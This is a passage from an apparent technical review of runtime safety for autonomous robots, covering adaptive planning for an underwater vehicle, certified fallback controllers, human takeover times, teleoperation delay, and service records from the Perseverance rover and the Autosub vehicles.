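Nothing has broken, and the extra safe cleaning time has slightly lowered the estimated damage rate. The worst-case risk still rises, because the engineers were 10% confident that the cleaning rate was below 0.12, which includes the possibility that it was zero. The longer the vehicle cleans without success, the better a cleaning rate of zero fits the evidence. If the growth is impossible to remove, a vehicle that keeps trying indefinitely will eventually break something, however low the damage rate is.

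Zhao and colleagues report the same effect in their supplement. For one chain, the interval for the chance of avoiding damage widened only slightly over the first three attempts. Before the fourth, its lower end fell below the required 95%. No plan then met the requirements, so the vehicle skipped the chain.

### Six chains and a shrinking list of plans

The main demonstration has six chains arranged in a hexagon. The vehicle must keep the probability of damage during the mission at or below 5% and must not expect to use more energy than it has left. Of the plans that meet both requirements, it picks the one that cleans the most chains, choosing at random if several tie.

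The vehicle runs a new check before every cleaning attempt, so its plan for the later chains is provisional. At chain 3, four chains remained, including chain 3. The vehicle only needed to consider plans that included cleaning chain 3, because it would skip the chain if none of them passed. That left eight plans, one for each combination of cleaning or skipping the other three chains. The vehicle needed three attempts to clean chain 3.

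| Attempt | Plans that passed | Plan chosen | Chains in the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 8 | 1 | 4 | Failed |
| Second | 2 to 8 | 3, at random from 2, 3 and 5 | 3 | Failed |
| Third | 4 to 8 | 5 | 3 | Cleaned |

The energy limit ruled plans out here. Each failed attempt used energy and raised the vehicle's estimate of how much the remaining work would need. After the first failure, it no longer had enough energy to clean all four chains. After the second, it no longer had enough for plans 2 and 3, but it still had enough for plan 5, which cleans just as many chains. The model gives each chain its own cleaning energy, so plan 5 presumably skips a chain that takes more energy to clean. A simpler vehicle that dropped one chain after every failure would have given up a chain it could still clean.

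When the vehicle reached its last chain, it had cleaned three, skipped one and found one that didn't need cleaning.

Two failures in a row on one chain should have been rare according to the engineers' figures. Even at a cleaning rate of only 0.12, an attempt would fail about one time in eight, and two in a row would happen less than 2% of the time. Either the run was unlucky or the simulated chain was harder to clean than the priors implied. The vehicle could adapt in either case, because its weak prior let it change its plan after a single failure.

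That quick response may not last through a long mission, because old data slow this estimator too. In the supplement, Zhao and colleagues use one failure rate for all the chains because the chains are close together. If the vehicle in the invented case had cleaned for 200 units without a failure instead of 20, its first failure would have raised the upper estimate to only 0.006, not 0.034. Zhao and colleagues suggest using change-point detection when the true rates change, but they don't include it in their simulated mission.

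### How long the checks take

Each additional chain ahead doubles the number of plans. There are 32 ways to clean or skip five chains and 2⁶ = 64 ways for six. Leaving out the plans that skip the current chain halves these numbers but doesn't stop the doubling. At a hypothetical tenth of a second per plan, the vehicle would need about 3 seconds to check the remaining plans for six chains and almost 15 hours for twenty.

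Zhao and colleagues timed the checks in ten runs. They plotted the times and described them only as reasonable for this mission. The times varied little from run to run and fell as the vehicle moved along the chains. Nearly all the computation went into the model checker, PRISM-PSY, which turns the intervals for the rates into intervals for risk and energy. Updating the estimates and choosing the best plan took almost no time.

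A vehicle beside a chain can probably wait a few seconds before it tries again, although holding its position against a current uses energy. For a longer mission, engineers could have it compare plans for only the next few chains and reserve some energy for the others. It might then miss the best plan, but the check would finish in time.

### What the underwater trial leaves open

Zhao and colleagues follow one simulated mission in detail and show that the method can change a plan sensibly while the mission is under way. They don't run the same mission with a vehicle that uses single estimates or a fixed number of retries, so the trial doesn't show how many more chains the vehicle cleans with the method or how much more damage it avoids.

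The simulated world is also easy to model. According to the supplement by Zhao and colleagues, users set the probabilities and rates for each chain, and the vehicle's model contains these same quantities. An attempt can end in success, failure or damage, and the vehicle always knows which occurred. Zhao and colleagues say that their framework is for robots whose true state is observable. A real water jet might crack a link without the vehicle detecting it, and the vehicle would then count the attempt as safe.

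The trial also only partly achieves the independence that Zhao and colleagues require of runtime verification. Their software runs separately from the vehicle's basic navigation and control, but the same application checks the plans, runs the mission and chooses the next plan. If it overestimated the remaining energy, for example, it could choose and approve a plan that needs more energy than the vehicle has left. A real vehicle would need a second, simpler check, such as a battery level at which it always turns back.

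### Choosing a fallback for the path ahead

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, do most of the calculation before the robot sets out, because a robot about to leave a pavement has no time to run a model checker. Their robot is meant for jobs such as parcel delivery, travels at up to 1.5 m/s and must stay within a metre of its planned path. The design is a version of Simplex with several fallback controllers.

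Whether a fallback can recover depends on the path ahead as well as the robot's position. If the robot has drifted left, for example, a left bend brings the path back towards it and a right bend takes the path further away. Jäger and colleagues calculate a separate recoverable set for each small range of bends, such as those with a radius of between about 1.05 and 1.18 metres. A single set for all bends would have to exclude every state from which the robot might fail to recover on the worst one.

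Before the mission, they go through the following steps for each fallback:

1. They find a small central region of position and heading errors. Once the robot is inside it, the fallback keeps reducing the error on every bend in the permitted range.
2. They divide all the possible errors into cells.
3. For each cell and each range of bends, they calculate a region that contains every route the robot could take under the fallback.
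4. They certify the cell if all these routes stay within a metre of the path and reach the central region. If the test fails, they split the cell and try again, down to a minimum size.

They also record the longest time any certified recovery takes. During the mission, the robot fits a circle to the planned path to estimate the bends it could meet within that time. The monitor predicts where the unverified controller's next command would take the robot, and allows the command if at least one fallback is certified to recover from that position for all of those bends. If none is, the monitor rejects the command and hands control to the fallback that passed the most recent check.

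The order of these conditions matters because it requires a single fallback to work on every bend the robot might meet. Having one fallback for left bends and another for right bends isn't enough, because the robot would have to choose between them before it knew which bend was coming. By the same rule, a monitor would not have certified either exit once the vehicle under the ice had only 40 minutes of battery left.

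Once a fallback is in control, the monitor may switch to another that recovers faster if the new one has also certified the robot's predicted position. Each such switch must shorten the guaranteed recovery time, so the robot can't alternate between fallbacks indefinitely. The unverified controller regains control only when the robot is well inside the central region.

### From equations to a physical robot

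Jäger and colleagues tested the design in three stages. They first checked whether the switching rules were correct by simulating the robot with the same equations they had used to certify the fallbacks. Because the simulated robot obeyed these equations exactly, predicting its position one control step ahead was enough to guarantee safety.

The equations treat speed and turning rate as if the controller could set them directly, but a real robot responds more slowly because it has mass and its motors need time. Suppose a robot is moving at 1.5 m/s and heading 30 degrees away from its path, so it drifts sideways at 0.75 m/s. If it needs 0.3 seconds to begin turning back, it drifts another 22 centimetres, almost a quarter of the permitted metre. A monitor that predicted only 0.05 seconds ahead would calculate a drift of less than 4 centimetres and could switch too late.

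The second stage therefore used Gazebo, a robot simulator that includes effects missing from the equations, to find how far ahead the monitor must predict. In the third stage, Jäger and colleagues ran the design on the physical robot and found that the prediction time from Gazebo was close to what the robot needed. They also let a controller trained on examples of driving steer the robot. The design protected the robot from this controller's mistakes and from faults they injected.

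Testing in stages is useful because each stage removes an assumption made in the one before. If the researchers had stopped after the first stage, they would have had a correct proof, but the switching rule might have acted too late on a real robot. If they had tested only on hardware and the robot had left its path, they could not easily have told whether the switching rule was wrong or the prediction time was too short.

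The monitor needed 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which was less than a tenth of the time between commands. At full speed, the robot moves about 6 millimetres during the slowest decision. Safety depends on the worst time, which was almost 150 times the average. That time is a measured maximum rather than a proven limit, so a slower decision might occur in a longer trial. The monitor ran on a 35-watt Intel Core i7 processor, which uses more power than many small robots can spare.

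These times are short because the robot mostly looks up results that engineers calculated beforehand. Those results cover only the conditions the engineers included, and Jäger and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited to the range of parameters fixed at the design stage. The underwater vehicle can put a newly learned rate into its model, but the delivery robot can't certify a new cell while driving.

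Curvature is also an unusually convenient parameter, because the robot has the planned path and so knows each bend in advance. Jäger and colleagues say that the method could use other parameters, such as environmental conditions or physical properties of the robot, but it would then need limits on them that hold until the recovery is complete. A robot crossing rubble can't use a map to find out how much grip the next few metres will give. It would have to allow for a wide range of surfaces, and the set of certified positions would shrink towards the single cautious set that the method was designed to avoid.

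The bend is also estimated, by fitting a circle to points on the path. Jäger and colleagues describe the choice of how many points to use as a tradeoff critical to safety. A fit over a long stretch can smooth a short, sharp bend into a gentle one, and the monitor would then look up the wrong set. A fit over a very short stretch reacts to small irregularities in the path.

### Faults that nobody injected

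The researchers in both trials knew what could go wrong because they had programmed or injected it. Such trials are good for testing whether a monitor works, but not for estimating how often the robot would be safe in a real mission.

Suppose a team injects 100 faults and the robot handles every one. If the faults were a random sample of those that will occur in service, the team could be 95% confident that the robot handles at least 97% of faults in service, because a robot that handled fewer would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 100 tests. But engineers choose the faults from a list of those they thought of, so the sample isn't random, and it leaves out the faults they also failed to consider when they designed the monitor. If the robot handled another 900 faults from the same list, the calculated 97% would rise to 99.7%, but the faults missing from the list would still be untested.

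If the delivery robot's engineers had assumed that its wheels always grip, wet leaves on the pavement would be a fault of this kind. The monitor would keep using recoverable sets calculated for good grip, as in the braking example on slippery ground. A frayed rope caught around a chain could have a similar effect on the underwater vehicle. The vehicle would record failed attempts and stop trying, as it should, but its model has no state for a tangled vehicle, so it would still predict that the vehicle can travel to the next chain.

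A simulator written by the same people has the same gaps. They can make the water muddier or the motors weaker, but the simulation will include a rope only if someone thought to add one. Hardware trials are better in this respect because real floors and motors can behave in ways nobody modelled. In the delivery trial, the physical robot could have revealed a delay that Gazebo had left out, but not the effect of wet leaves, because the floor was dry.

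The list of injected faults is even less representative when the robot faces an adversary, because engineers usually choose faults that seem likely, while an adversary looks for faults that make the robot fail. An adversary who learns which faults the robot has handled in testing can rule those out and narrow the search.

Engineers can roughly estimate how many faults they have missed by asking two teams to list faults separately. Say one team lists 40 faults and the other 30, and 20 faults appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all faults, which suggests a total of 60. The two lists together contain 50 different faults, so about 10 are missing. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all faults are equally easy to think of. Neither is quite true, because engineers with similar training tend to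 overlook the same things, so the real number of missing faults is probably higher.

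## Experiments on how quickly people can intervene

When a robot has a fault that its engineers did not list, its operator is often the last defence. The reaction budget included an invented figure of 2.5 seconds for the operator to notice a hazard and decide what to do. Researchers have measured a similar kind of delay in people whose cars drive themselves until the driver has to take over. Like robot operators, these drivers watch a machine that works well most of the time, but they sit inside it, see the road directly and have no radio link to wait for.

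### From the warning to the first action

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from a warning, or a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The mean of 520 group averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

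Much of this range reflects how much time the drivers were given. One group braked 0.87 seconds after a red stop sign appeared, while another took almost 20 seconds to respond to a 60-second countdown. Drivers who have time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seats, so a long takeover time may only mean that the situation wasn't urgent.

The table shows how much various conditions changed the average when researchers compared them within the same study. An asterisk marks results from five or fewer studies.

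| Condition | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task | +0.29 s |
| Able to anticipate the warning* | −0.54 s |
| Warning given, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |

Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and process the warning. A robot's operator could probably save some time by keeping both hands on the controller. Age had no consistent effect on how quickly drivers intervened, perhaps because older drivers compensate for slower reactions by being more cautious.

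An average is a poor basis for a time limit. For example, an operator's takeover times might average 2.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds and a long tail of slow responses (a log-normal distribution). That operator would miss a 2.7-second limit 41% of the time, a 5-second limit 6% of the time, and a 7-second limit 1% of the time.

The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) examined 100 articles and found that researchers had recommended giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds to take over. In the studies behind these recommendations, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, and the margin added to that time averaged 6 seconds. A robot that allowed the same total time would have to warn its operator 8.65 seconds before the harm. If its sensors had a range of only 12 metres, it could travel at no more than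 1.4 m/s, even with no link delay.

### Taking control and regaining safety

A car may keep getting closer to a collision after the driver takes control. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied recordings from real roads, including 2,031 takeovers in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these takeovers, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

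The drivers didn't necessarily make matters worse, since they often stepped in while the gap was closing, and brakes need time to reverse that. A designer who stops timing when the driver first touches the pedal will underestimate how long the danger lasts. Timing can also start too late if it begins when the automation switches off, because in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had already begun to act by then.

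A quick response can also be wrong. According to Liang and colleagues, researchers usually count a takeover as complete when the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10%. This measure does not distinguish between swerving towards an obstacle and swerving away from it. Zhang and colleagues note that several experiments found fast but hazardous reactions, with severe braking or steering, when drivers had little time or a heavy mental workload.

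Takeover time is not a reliable measure of how hard a decision is. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers who had to choose between braking and steering took over in 2.66 seconds on average, while those who only had to keep the car in its lane took 3.43 seconds. This is probably because researchers tended to put the difficult choices in the more urgent scenarios.

### Losing track and trusting too much

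An operator needs situation awareness to decide well, which means understanding what is happening around the machine and what is likely to happen next. People steering a vehicle keep this understanding up to date because every movement depends on it, but those who only watch can let it lapse without immediate consequence and then have to rebuild it when the alarm sounds.

Experimenters often give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over. Liang and colleagues cite a study that found drivers given this long had low situation awareness, even though seven seconds is more than twice the average takeover time. They also cite evidence that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet ready varies little between situations. Drivers can therefore have their hands on the wheel well before they understand why they need to take over.

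Operators of remote vehicles are at a further disadvantage because they see only what the sensors transmit and can't feel the vehicle brake or slide (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025, *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*). An operator who switches between vehicles must also get used to a new scene each time.

Operators can also rely too much on a machine, either by expecting it to handle situations it can't or by waiting for a warning that comes too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations that their lane-keeping systems couldn't handle. One car warned the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. Even the fastest group in the meta-analysis took 0.69 seconds. To have a reasonable chance of keeping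 either car in its lane, a driver would have had to watch the road and act without waiting for the warning.

Those tests measured the cars' warnings, so they don't show how many drivers would have waited. Takeover times can't show this either, because someone who never reacts has no takeover time. Zhang and colleagues say that participants sometimes never reacted and that the reported averages leave them out. If 19 of 20 participants respond after 2.5 seconds on average and the last one never does, the reported average is 2.5 seconds, which doesn't reflect the 5% who never responded. An experiment on over-reliance has to count these participants. It should also make automation failures rare, because participants who see one every few minutes will keep watching for the next.

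### Driving and handling objects over a slow link

A remote operator sees events late, and their commands take effect later still, which affects precise work first. In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, 34 participants did four tasks on a surgical simulator. The tasks took between 36% and 56% longer with a delay of 150 milliseconds than with none. Musicant and colleagues tested the same delay on 29 students driving a simulated car through city traffic, which leaves more room for small errors than surgery does, and found no significant loss of performance compared with a delay of 50 milliseconds.

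In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to steer a simulated robot along a route with delays of 0 to 500 milliseconds. As the delay grew, the participants drove more slowly and strayed further from the route. The first significant drop in performance from one tested delay to the next was between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

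Chen and colleagues also found no significant change between 400 and 500 milliseconds and suggest that people reach a limit at 400. Ten participants are too few to establish this. The confidence interval for the fall in speed between 400 and 500 milliseconds includes the fall they measured between 200 and 300, so performance may well have kept declining beyond 400.

Musicant and colleagues summarise a simulation by Brudnak in which a 500-millisecond delay reduced an unmanned ground vehicle's speed by 30% and increased its deviation from the path by 148%. Brudnak also tested a predictive display, which shows the operator an estimate of the vehicle's current position. With this display, the vehicle was still about 10% slower than without delay and deviated about 60% more from the path. In the experiment with 29 students, a predictive display made no significant difference, probably because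 a delay of 150 milliseconds had done so little harm.

A predictive display also depends on a model of the vehicle. If the brakes have weakened since the model was made, the display can show the vehicle stopping in front of an obstacle that it is about to hit.

The vehicle may cause more of the delay than the network does. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports a trial in which a car took up to 750 milliseconds to carry out a steering command, largely because of its steering system. The researchers considered the car safe to drive at less than 20 km/h. At 20 km/h, a car travels about 4 metres in 750 milliseconds.

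### Move and wait

When the delay grows to a second or more, operators switch to making a small movement, waiting to see its result, and then making the next one. Sheridan and Ferrell tested a simple manipulator with delays of up to 3.2 seconds in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963). In later experiments, Ferrell found that most operators adopted this move-and-wait strategy without being told to (*Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, 1965).

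The strategy makes the duration of a task predictable. If the task takes $T_0$ without delay and requires *N* separate movements, the link delay is $t_d$ and the operator's reaction time is $t_r$, then approximately

$$T = T_0 + N\,(t_d + t_r)$$

A 20-second task with eight movements would take about 50 seconds with a delay of 3.5 seconds and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. With a delay of five minutes each way, it would take about 80 minutes.

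*Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) tested the strategy on a more capable arm that copied the operator's arm and hand movements. Black delayed the picture 3.5 seconds by running video tape between two recorders 26 inches apart. Three participants stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and lowered a plate over a peg. Completion time rose in proportion to the number of waits, as in Ferrell's work. Positioning the object took a larger share of the total time than without delay, because the final approach needs the most corrections.

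Waiting works if nothing important moves during the wait. In 3.5 seconds, a current of 0.3 m/s carries an underwater vehicle about a metre, so each picture shows the combined effect of the operator's last command and the drift. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* reports a related experiment on remote surgery. At delays above 1.5 seconds, participants preserved their accuracy by moving and pausing. When the experimenters set the pace and imposed a time limit, errors continued to grow and some participants couldn't finish within 90 seconds. Operators responding to a hazard that develops by itself can't set their own pace either.

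### One operator and several robots

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate at the same time. A common formula is

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

Neglect time is how long an operator can leave a robot alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore it to that level. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) relate neglect time to the robot's autonomy and interface design.

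If a robot can work alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 50/10 + 1 = 6. Each robot's 50-second neglect time is just long enough for the operator to spend 10 seconds on each of the other five.

*On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) points out that the formula ignores false alarms and assumes that the operator switches between robots in sequence. Real robots don't ask for help in sequence. The table shows how long a robot would wait for attention if the neglect and interaction times varied randomly around the same averages (with exponential distributions). It also shows how long the last robot would wait if all of them raised an alarm at once and each needed exactly 10 seconds.

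| Robots | Average wait, random alarms | Longest wait, simultaneous alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 s | 10 s |
| 3 | 3.8 s | 20 s |
| 4 | 6.5 s | 30 s |
| 6 | 14.2 s | 50 s |

With six robots and random alarms, about seven in ten requests come while the operator is busy with another robot. In a hostile setting, simultaneous alarms are likely because the robots share their surroundings. If six underwater vehicles enter the same muddy water and each needs help within 20 seconds, the operator can finish helping only two in time. An opponent could cause this by disturbing all the robots at once.

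The same change may also shorten the neglect time. If it falls from 50 to 20 seconds, the fan-out falls from 6 to 3, and an operator with six robots has twice as many as one person can manage. An operator who still assumes 50 seconds will return to each robot 30 seconds too late. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish the time a robot can manage alone from the time its operator thinks it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle.

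### Warnings, confidence displays and vetoes

Liang and colleagues find that takeovers improve as the available time rises above what the driver needs, but get worse if the warning comes far too early. Drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a margin. In a hostile setting, the robot's detection delay often limits how early a warning can come.

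The form of the warning matters less than its timing. In a handful of studies, a sound or vibration shortened takeover time by about 1.4 seconds compared with a visual warning alone. A statistical model of all 129 studies estimates that adding a sound saves only about 0.5 seconds in a typical urgent case. Zhang and colleagues recommend improving preparation, training and sensor range instead of developing new warnings.

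Displays of the robot's confidence are meant to help the operator decide when to look more closely. In the meta-analysis, the nearest equivalent, lights at the edge of the driver's vision that indicate the state of the automation or its surroundings, had almost no effect on average takeover time. The lights might still have improved the drivers' decisions, which takeover time doesn't measure. A confidence display can do harm, because an operator who checks only the robots with low confidence will miss one that is confidently wrong, as a robot that relies on a neural network might be in smoke.

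Under approval by veto, the robot announces an action and carries it out unless the operator objects in time. This doesn't solve the problem of slow operators, because every late objection counts as approval. With the invented takeover times from earlier, a five-second window would be too short for 6% of objections, even if operators judged a proposal as quickly as they react to a warning. Judging a proposal usually takes longer, because the operator has to understand why the robot proposed the action.

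This problem gets worse when one operator supervises several robots. Suppose six robots propose actions at once, each will act after 30 seconds unless vetoed, and the operator needs 10 seconds to judge each proposal. The operator can judge three, and the other three robots go ahead without review. If the robots had to wait for consent instead, the operator would review every proposal, but the last robot would wait a minute. Requiring consent is therefore safer when waiting is harmless, but a veto may be safer when a delay could destroy the robot.

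This comparison rests only on arithmetic, and the takeover studies can't test it because their participants had to take control, not judge a proposal. Researchers could test it by inserting wrong proposals at rare, unpredictable moments and counting how many the operators stop. They should also count the correct proposals that operators stop, since an operator who vetoes everything would catch every error.

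### From students in simulators to operators in danger

Only 5 of the 129 takeover studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues think simulators can show whether a condition makes people faster or slower, but that the times in seconds may not carry over to real roads. The review by Liang and colleagues includes 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers. These takeovers took 1.14 seconds on average, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. They may also have differed from those in the meta-analysis in urgency and in the drivers' experience, so the use of simulators alone may not explain the gap.

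Simulator experiments could make people seem either slower or faster to intervene than they would be in practice. People in a simulator know they can't get hurt, which may make them slower to act. But they also expect something to happen, often after a practice run, and drivers were a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. An operator who has watched a robot work normally for six hours has neither advantage.

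Many participants, especially in the simpler simulators, are students. Trained operators should handle the controls better, but they may also have learned to trust a system that has never failed them. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) examines remote driving on real streets in Las Vegas, using harsh driving events as signs that a safety driver might have to intervene. It emphasizes training aimed at particular human limitations. However, driving on city streets doesn't reproduce the stress of a battlefield or a reactor accident.

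Even a perfect simulator would not be enough to measure the rarest responses. Zhang and colleagues note that accidents may come from very slow reactions that occur in fewer than one in 100,000 takeovers, for instance because the driver is asleep. A sample of 4,556 participants is much too small to show how often this happens, and they warn against using their results to set a safe time limit.

Training can also make an operator quick to take the wrong action. Someone who has practised handling weak thrusters may increase power within a second when a vehicle slows down. If the cause is a rope caught around the propeller, the extra power will wind the rope tighter.

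## Records of autonomous systems in service

Unlike the takeover experiments, service records cover real machines facing real dangers, with operators doing their ordinary work. Judging such a record requires knowing the system's exposure (how far or how often it operated) and all the outcomes, including losses. It also requires knowing what would have happened without the autonomy, which service records rarely show because operators don't repeat the same mission without it for comparison.

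### Perseverance on Mars

Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres from Earth (*Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026), so a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes each way. NASA's Perseverance rover scans for hazards up to about 15 metres ahead (Futurism, *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*). If operators on Earth had to check each 15-metre stretch before the rover crossed it, the 25-minute round trip would limit it to 36 metres an hour, even with a permanent link and instant decisions.

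Engineers called rover planners send a route before the drive. The rover measures the ground ahead by comparing images from two cameras, maps the obstacles and steers around them. It also compares successive images to measure how far it has moved, a technique called visual odometry. Counting wheel turns would not be enough, because wheels slip on sand.

*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mission team had commanded 42.3 km of driving by 11 December 2025. The table shows how much of that distance the rover drove in each mode. About 0.7% of the distance is not assigned to any mode.

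| What the rover does | Distance | Share | Longest distance in one Martian day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers around hazards by itself | 31.9 km | 75.3% | 403 m |
| Checks the ground, but stops at an obstacle | 0.3 km | 0.6% | 39 m |
| Follows the path from Earth without reacting to its own images | 9.9 km | 23.4% | 93 m |

Maimone and colleagues also write that the rover did over 90% of its driving autonomously, which doesn't match their table. The larger figure may include drives on which the rover analysed the terrain but still followed the path sent from Earth, though they don't explain the difference. For driving in which the rover could choose its own way around a hazard, 75% is the safer figure to use.

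The benefit is clearest in the last column. Planners never sent the rover more than 93 metres in a day on their instructions alone, but it drove 403 metres in a day when it could avoid hazards by itself. It also averaged 93 metres an hour in that mode, against 82 when it followed a fixed path, so the checks don't seem to slow it down. (The planners may have used fixed paths on harder ground, which would make them look slower than they are.)

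People on Earth still choose the rover's destination and route, mark the zones it must avoid, and decide how much slip it may tolerate. In a December 2025 demonstration, the team had an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, pick the waypoints for two drives, which NASA describes as a complex task that rover planners typically do by hand. The demonstration automated planning work on Earth without giving the rover any new decisions to make.

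The record is most informative where the ground differed from what the team expected. In autumn 2024, the rover began climbing a slope of 15 to 20 degrees that looked like ground it had crossed before. But the soil was much looser, and the rover kept stopping because its wheels slipped too much. The planners raised the slip limits, tried driving backwards and across the slope, and found a rockier route that gave better grip. At another site, slip exceeded 94% and the scientists decided to go elsewhere.

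Soon afterwards, the rover reached ground so featureless that visual odometry often found nothing to track. Visual odometry succeeded 99.83% of the time over the whole mission, but 34 of its failures, or 42% of the total, occurred on one 75-metre stretch. If the failures had been spread evenly, that stretch would have had about 0.14 failures. An average over 42 km is therefore a poor guide to the risk on the next 75 metres. Featureless terrain also contributed to the crash of the Ingenuity helicopter, which had travelled to Mars with the rover.

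In response, the planners disabled the usual fault protection and required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres. They could justify this because the ground was firm and the rover's designers had specified that it could free itself even after 20 metres of wheel movement without progress. The onboard software did not have this information in a usable form, so stopping was correct.

Some changes occurred in the rover itself. A processor that it uses to locate itself on orbital maps is not protected against radiation, and the team found at least 46 memory cells that could no longer hold their values reliably. The software now avoids those cells, runs the calculation more than once and accepts a position only if two answers agree to within about 10 centimetres. On 2 February 2026 the first run failed, the next two agreed, and the rover accepted the result. The team caused another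 fault when it changed some motor settings to prevent abrupt braking. The new settings led to high motor currents that stopped the steering on easy ground.

In most of these cases, the rover detected a problem and stopped, and people spent days working out the cause. This approach suits Mars because a parked rover is usually safe, but it would not work for a vehicle that has to keep moving to stay safe.

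It is hard to judge how safe the driving is from the distance alone. If every kilometre carried the same independent risk of losing the rover, 42 km without a loss would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 7% per kilometre. The team therefore has to rely mostly on its knowledge of the rover. For example, the team originally tested the motors for 40 km of driving and has since tested them to 150 km. During this work, it found that the rover was using its brakes much more than the original model had assumed.

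The ideal comparison for Perseverance would be an identical rover that could only follow paths sent from Earth, but none exists. The closest substitute is the older rover Curiosity, which did only about 6.2% of its driving autonomously, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). Perseverance passed Curiosity's total distance in a third as many Martian days. But Maimone and colleagues attribute this partly to a mission plan that allows long drives between sampling sites, so the onboard software doesn't explain the whole difference.

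### Underwater vehicles beneath ice

A vehicle under an ice shelf has no contact with its operators for most of the mission, and if it stops there, they will probably never recover it. Britain's Autosub vehicles, which are torpedo-shaped research robots, have made many such missions. Their team lost one, Autosub2, under an Antarctic ice shelf in 2005. One or two losses are too few to predict the risk of the next mission, but the vehicles had also survived many recorded faults.

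Most of those faults, however, happened where a ship could pick the vehicle up. A motor failure that delays work by an afternoon in open water may mean losing the vehicle under an ice shelf. The team therefore used the fault records to estimate how often faults occurred and asked experts how serious each one would have been elsewhere.

Griffiths et al., in *Results of Expert Judgments*, describe the exercise for the next vehicle, Autosub3. The exercise covered 67 faults from earlier operations. Ten independent experts and three from the project read a description of each fault and the distance of the mission. They then estimated the probability that the fault would have led to the loss of the vehicle in open water, near a coast, under sea ice and under an ice shelf.

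To turn these answers into a risk for a new mission, Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010), in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, adapted a method that medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive. Suppose fault *i* happened at distance $d_i$, when $n_i$ past missions had got at least that far, and the experts put the probability of loss at $e_i$. The chance of surviving to distance *d* is then

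$$S(d) = \prod_{d_i \le d}\left(1-\frac{e_i}{n_i}\right)$$

In an ordinary survival study, $e_i$ would be 1 for each death. Here a fault counts as a fraction of a loss.

In an invented record of ten missions, one fault occurred at 5 km, which all ten missions reached, and another at 20 km, which only four reached. The experts judge that under an ice shelf the first fault would have a 30% probability of causing the loss of the vehicle, and the second 50%. The chance of surviving a mission slightly longer than 20 km is then (1 − 0.3/10) × (1 − 0.5/4), or about 85%. If the experts' figures for open water are 2% and 5%, the chance is almost 99%, so the same vehicle with the same history is about ten times as likely to be lost under the ice.

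Operators can reduce this risk by first running the vehicle for more than 5 km where they can recover it. If nothing goes wrong, the vehicle is past the early fault and, by the formula, the risk for the remaining distance falls from about 15% to 12.5%. For one set of planned missions, the Autosub3 team considered trial distances of 28 to 48 km before each departure.

Repairs also lower the estimate, but only if they work. Suppose engineers have fixed the fault at 20 km and are 90% sure of the repair. They can cut the fault's probability of causing a loss from 50% to 5%, which lowers the total risk in the example from 15% to about 4% without a trial run. If only 50% confidence was justified, the total risk is about 9%. Brito and Dawson (2020) point out that risk estimates for extreme environments depend heavily on such judgements, yet earlier research had not examined how reliably experts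 make them.

The Autosub3 team estimated a 20% probability of losing the vehicle during a set of missions beneath a glacier, or 23% with 30 km of sea ice in front of the glacier, and treated both risks as acceptable. These probabilities are high for a machine that took years to build. The calculation is useful because it lets the vehicle's owners decide beforehand whether the science is worth the risk.

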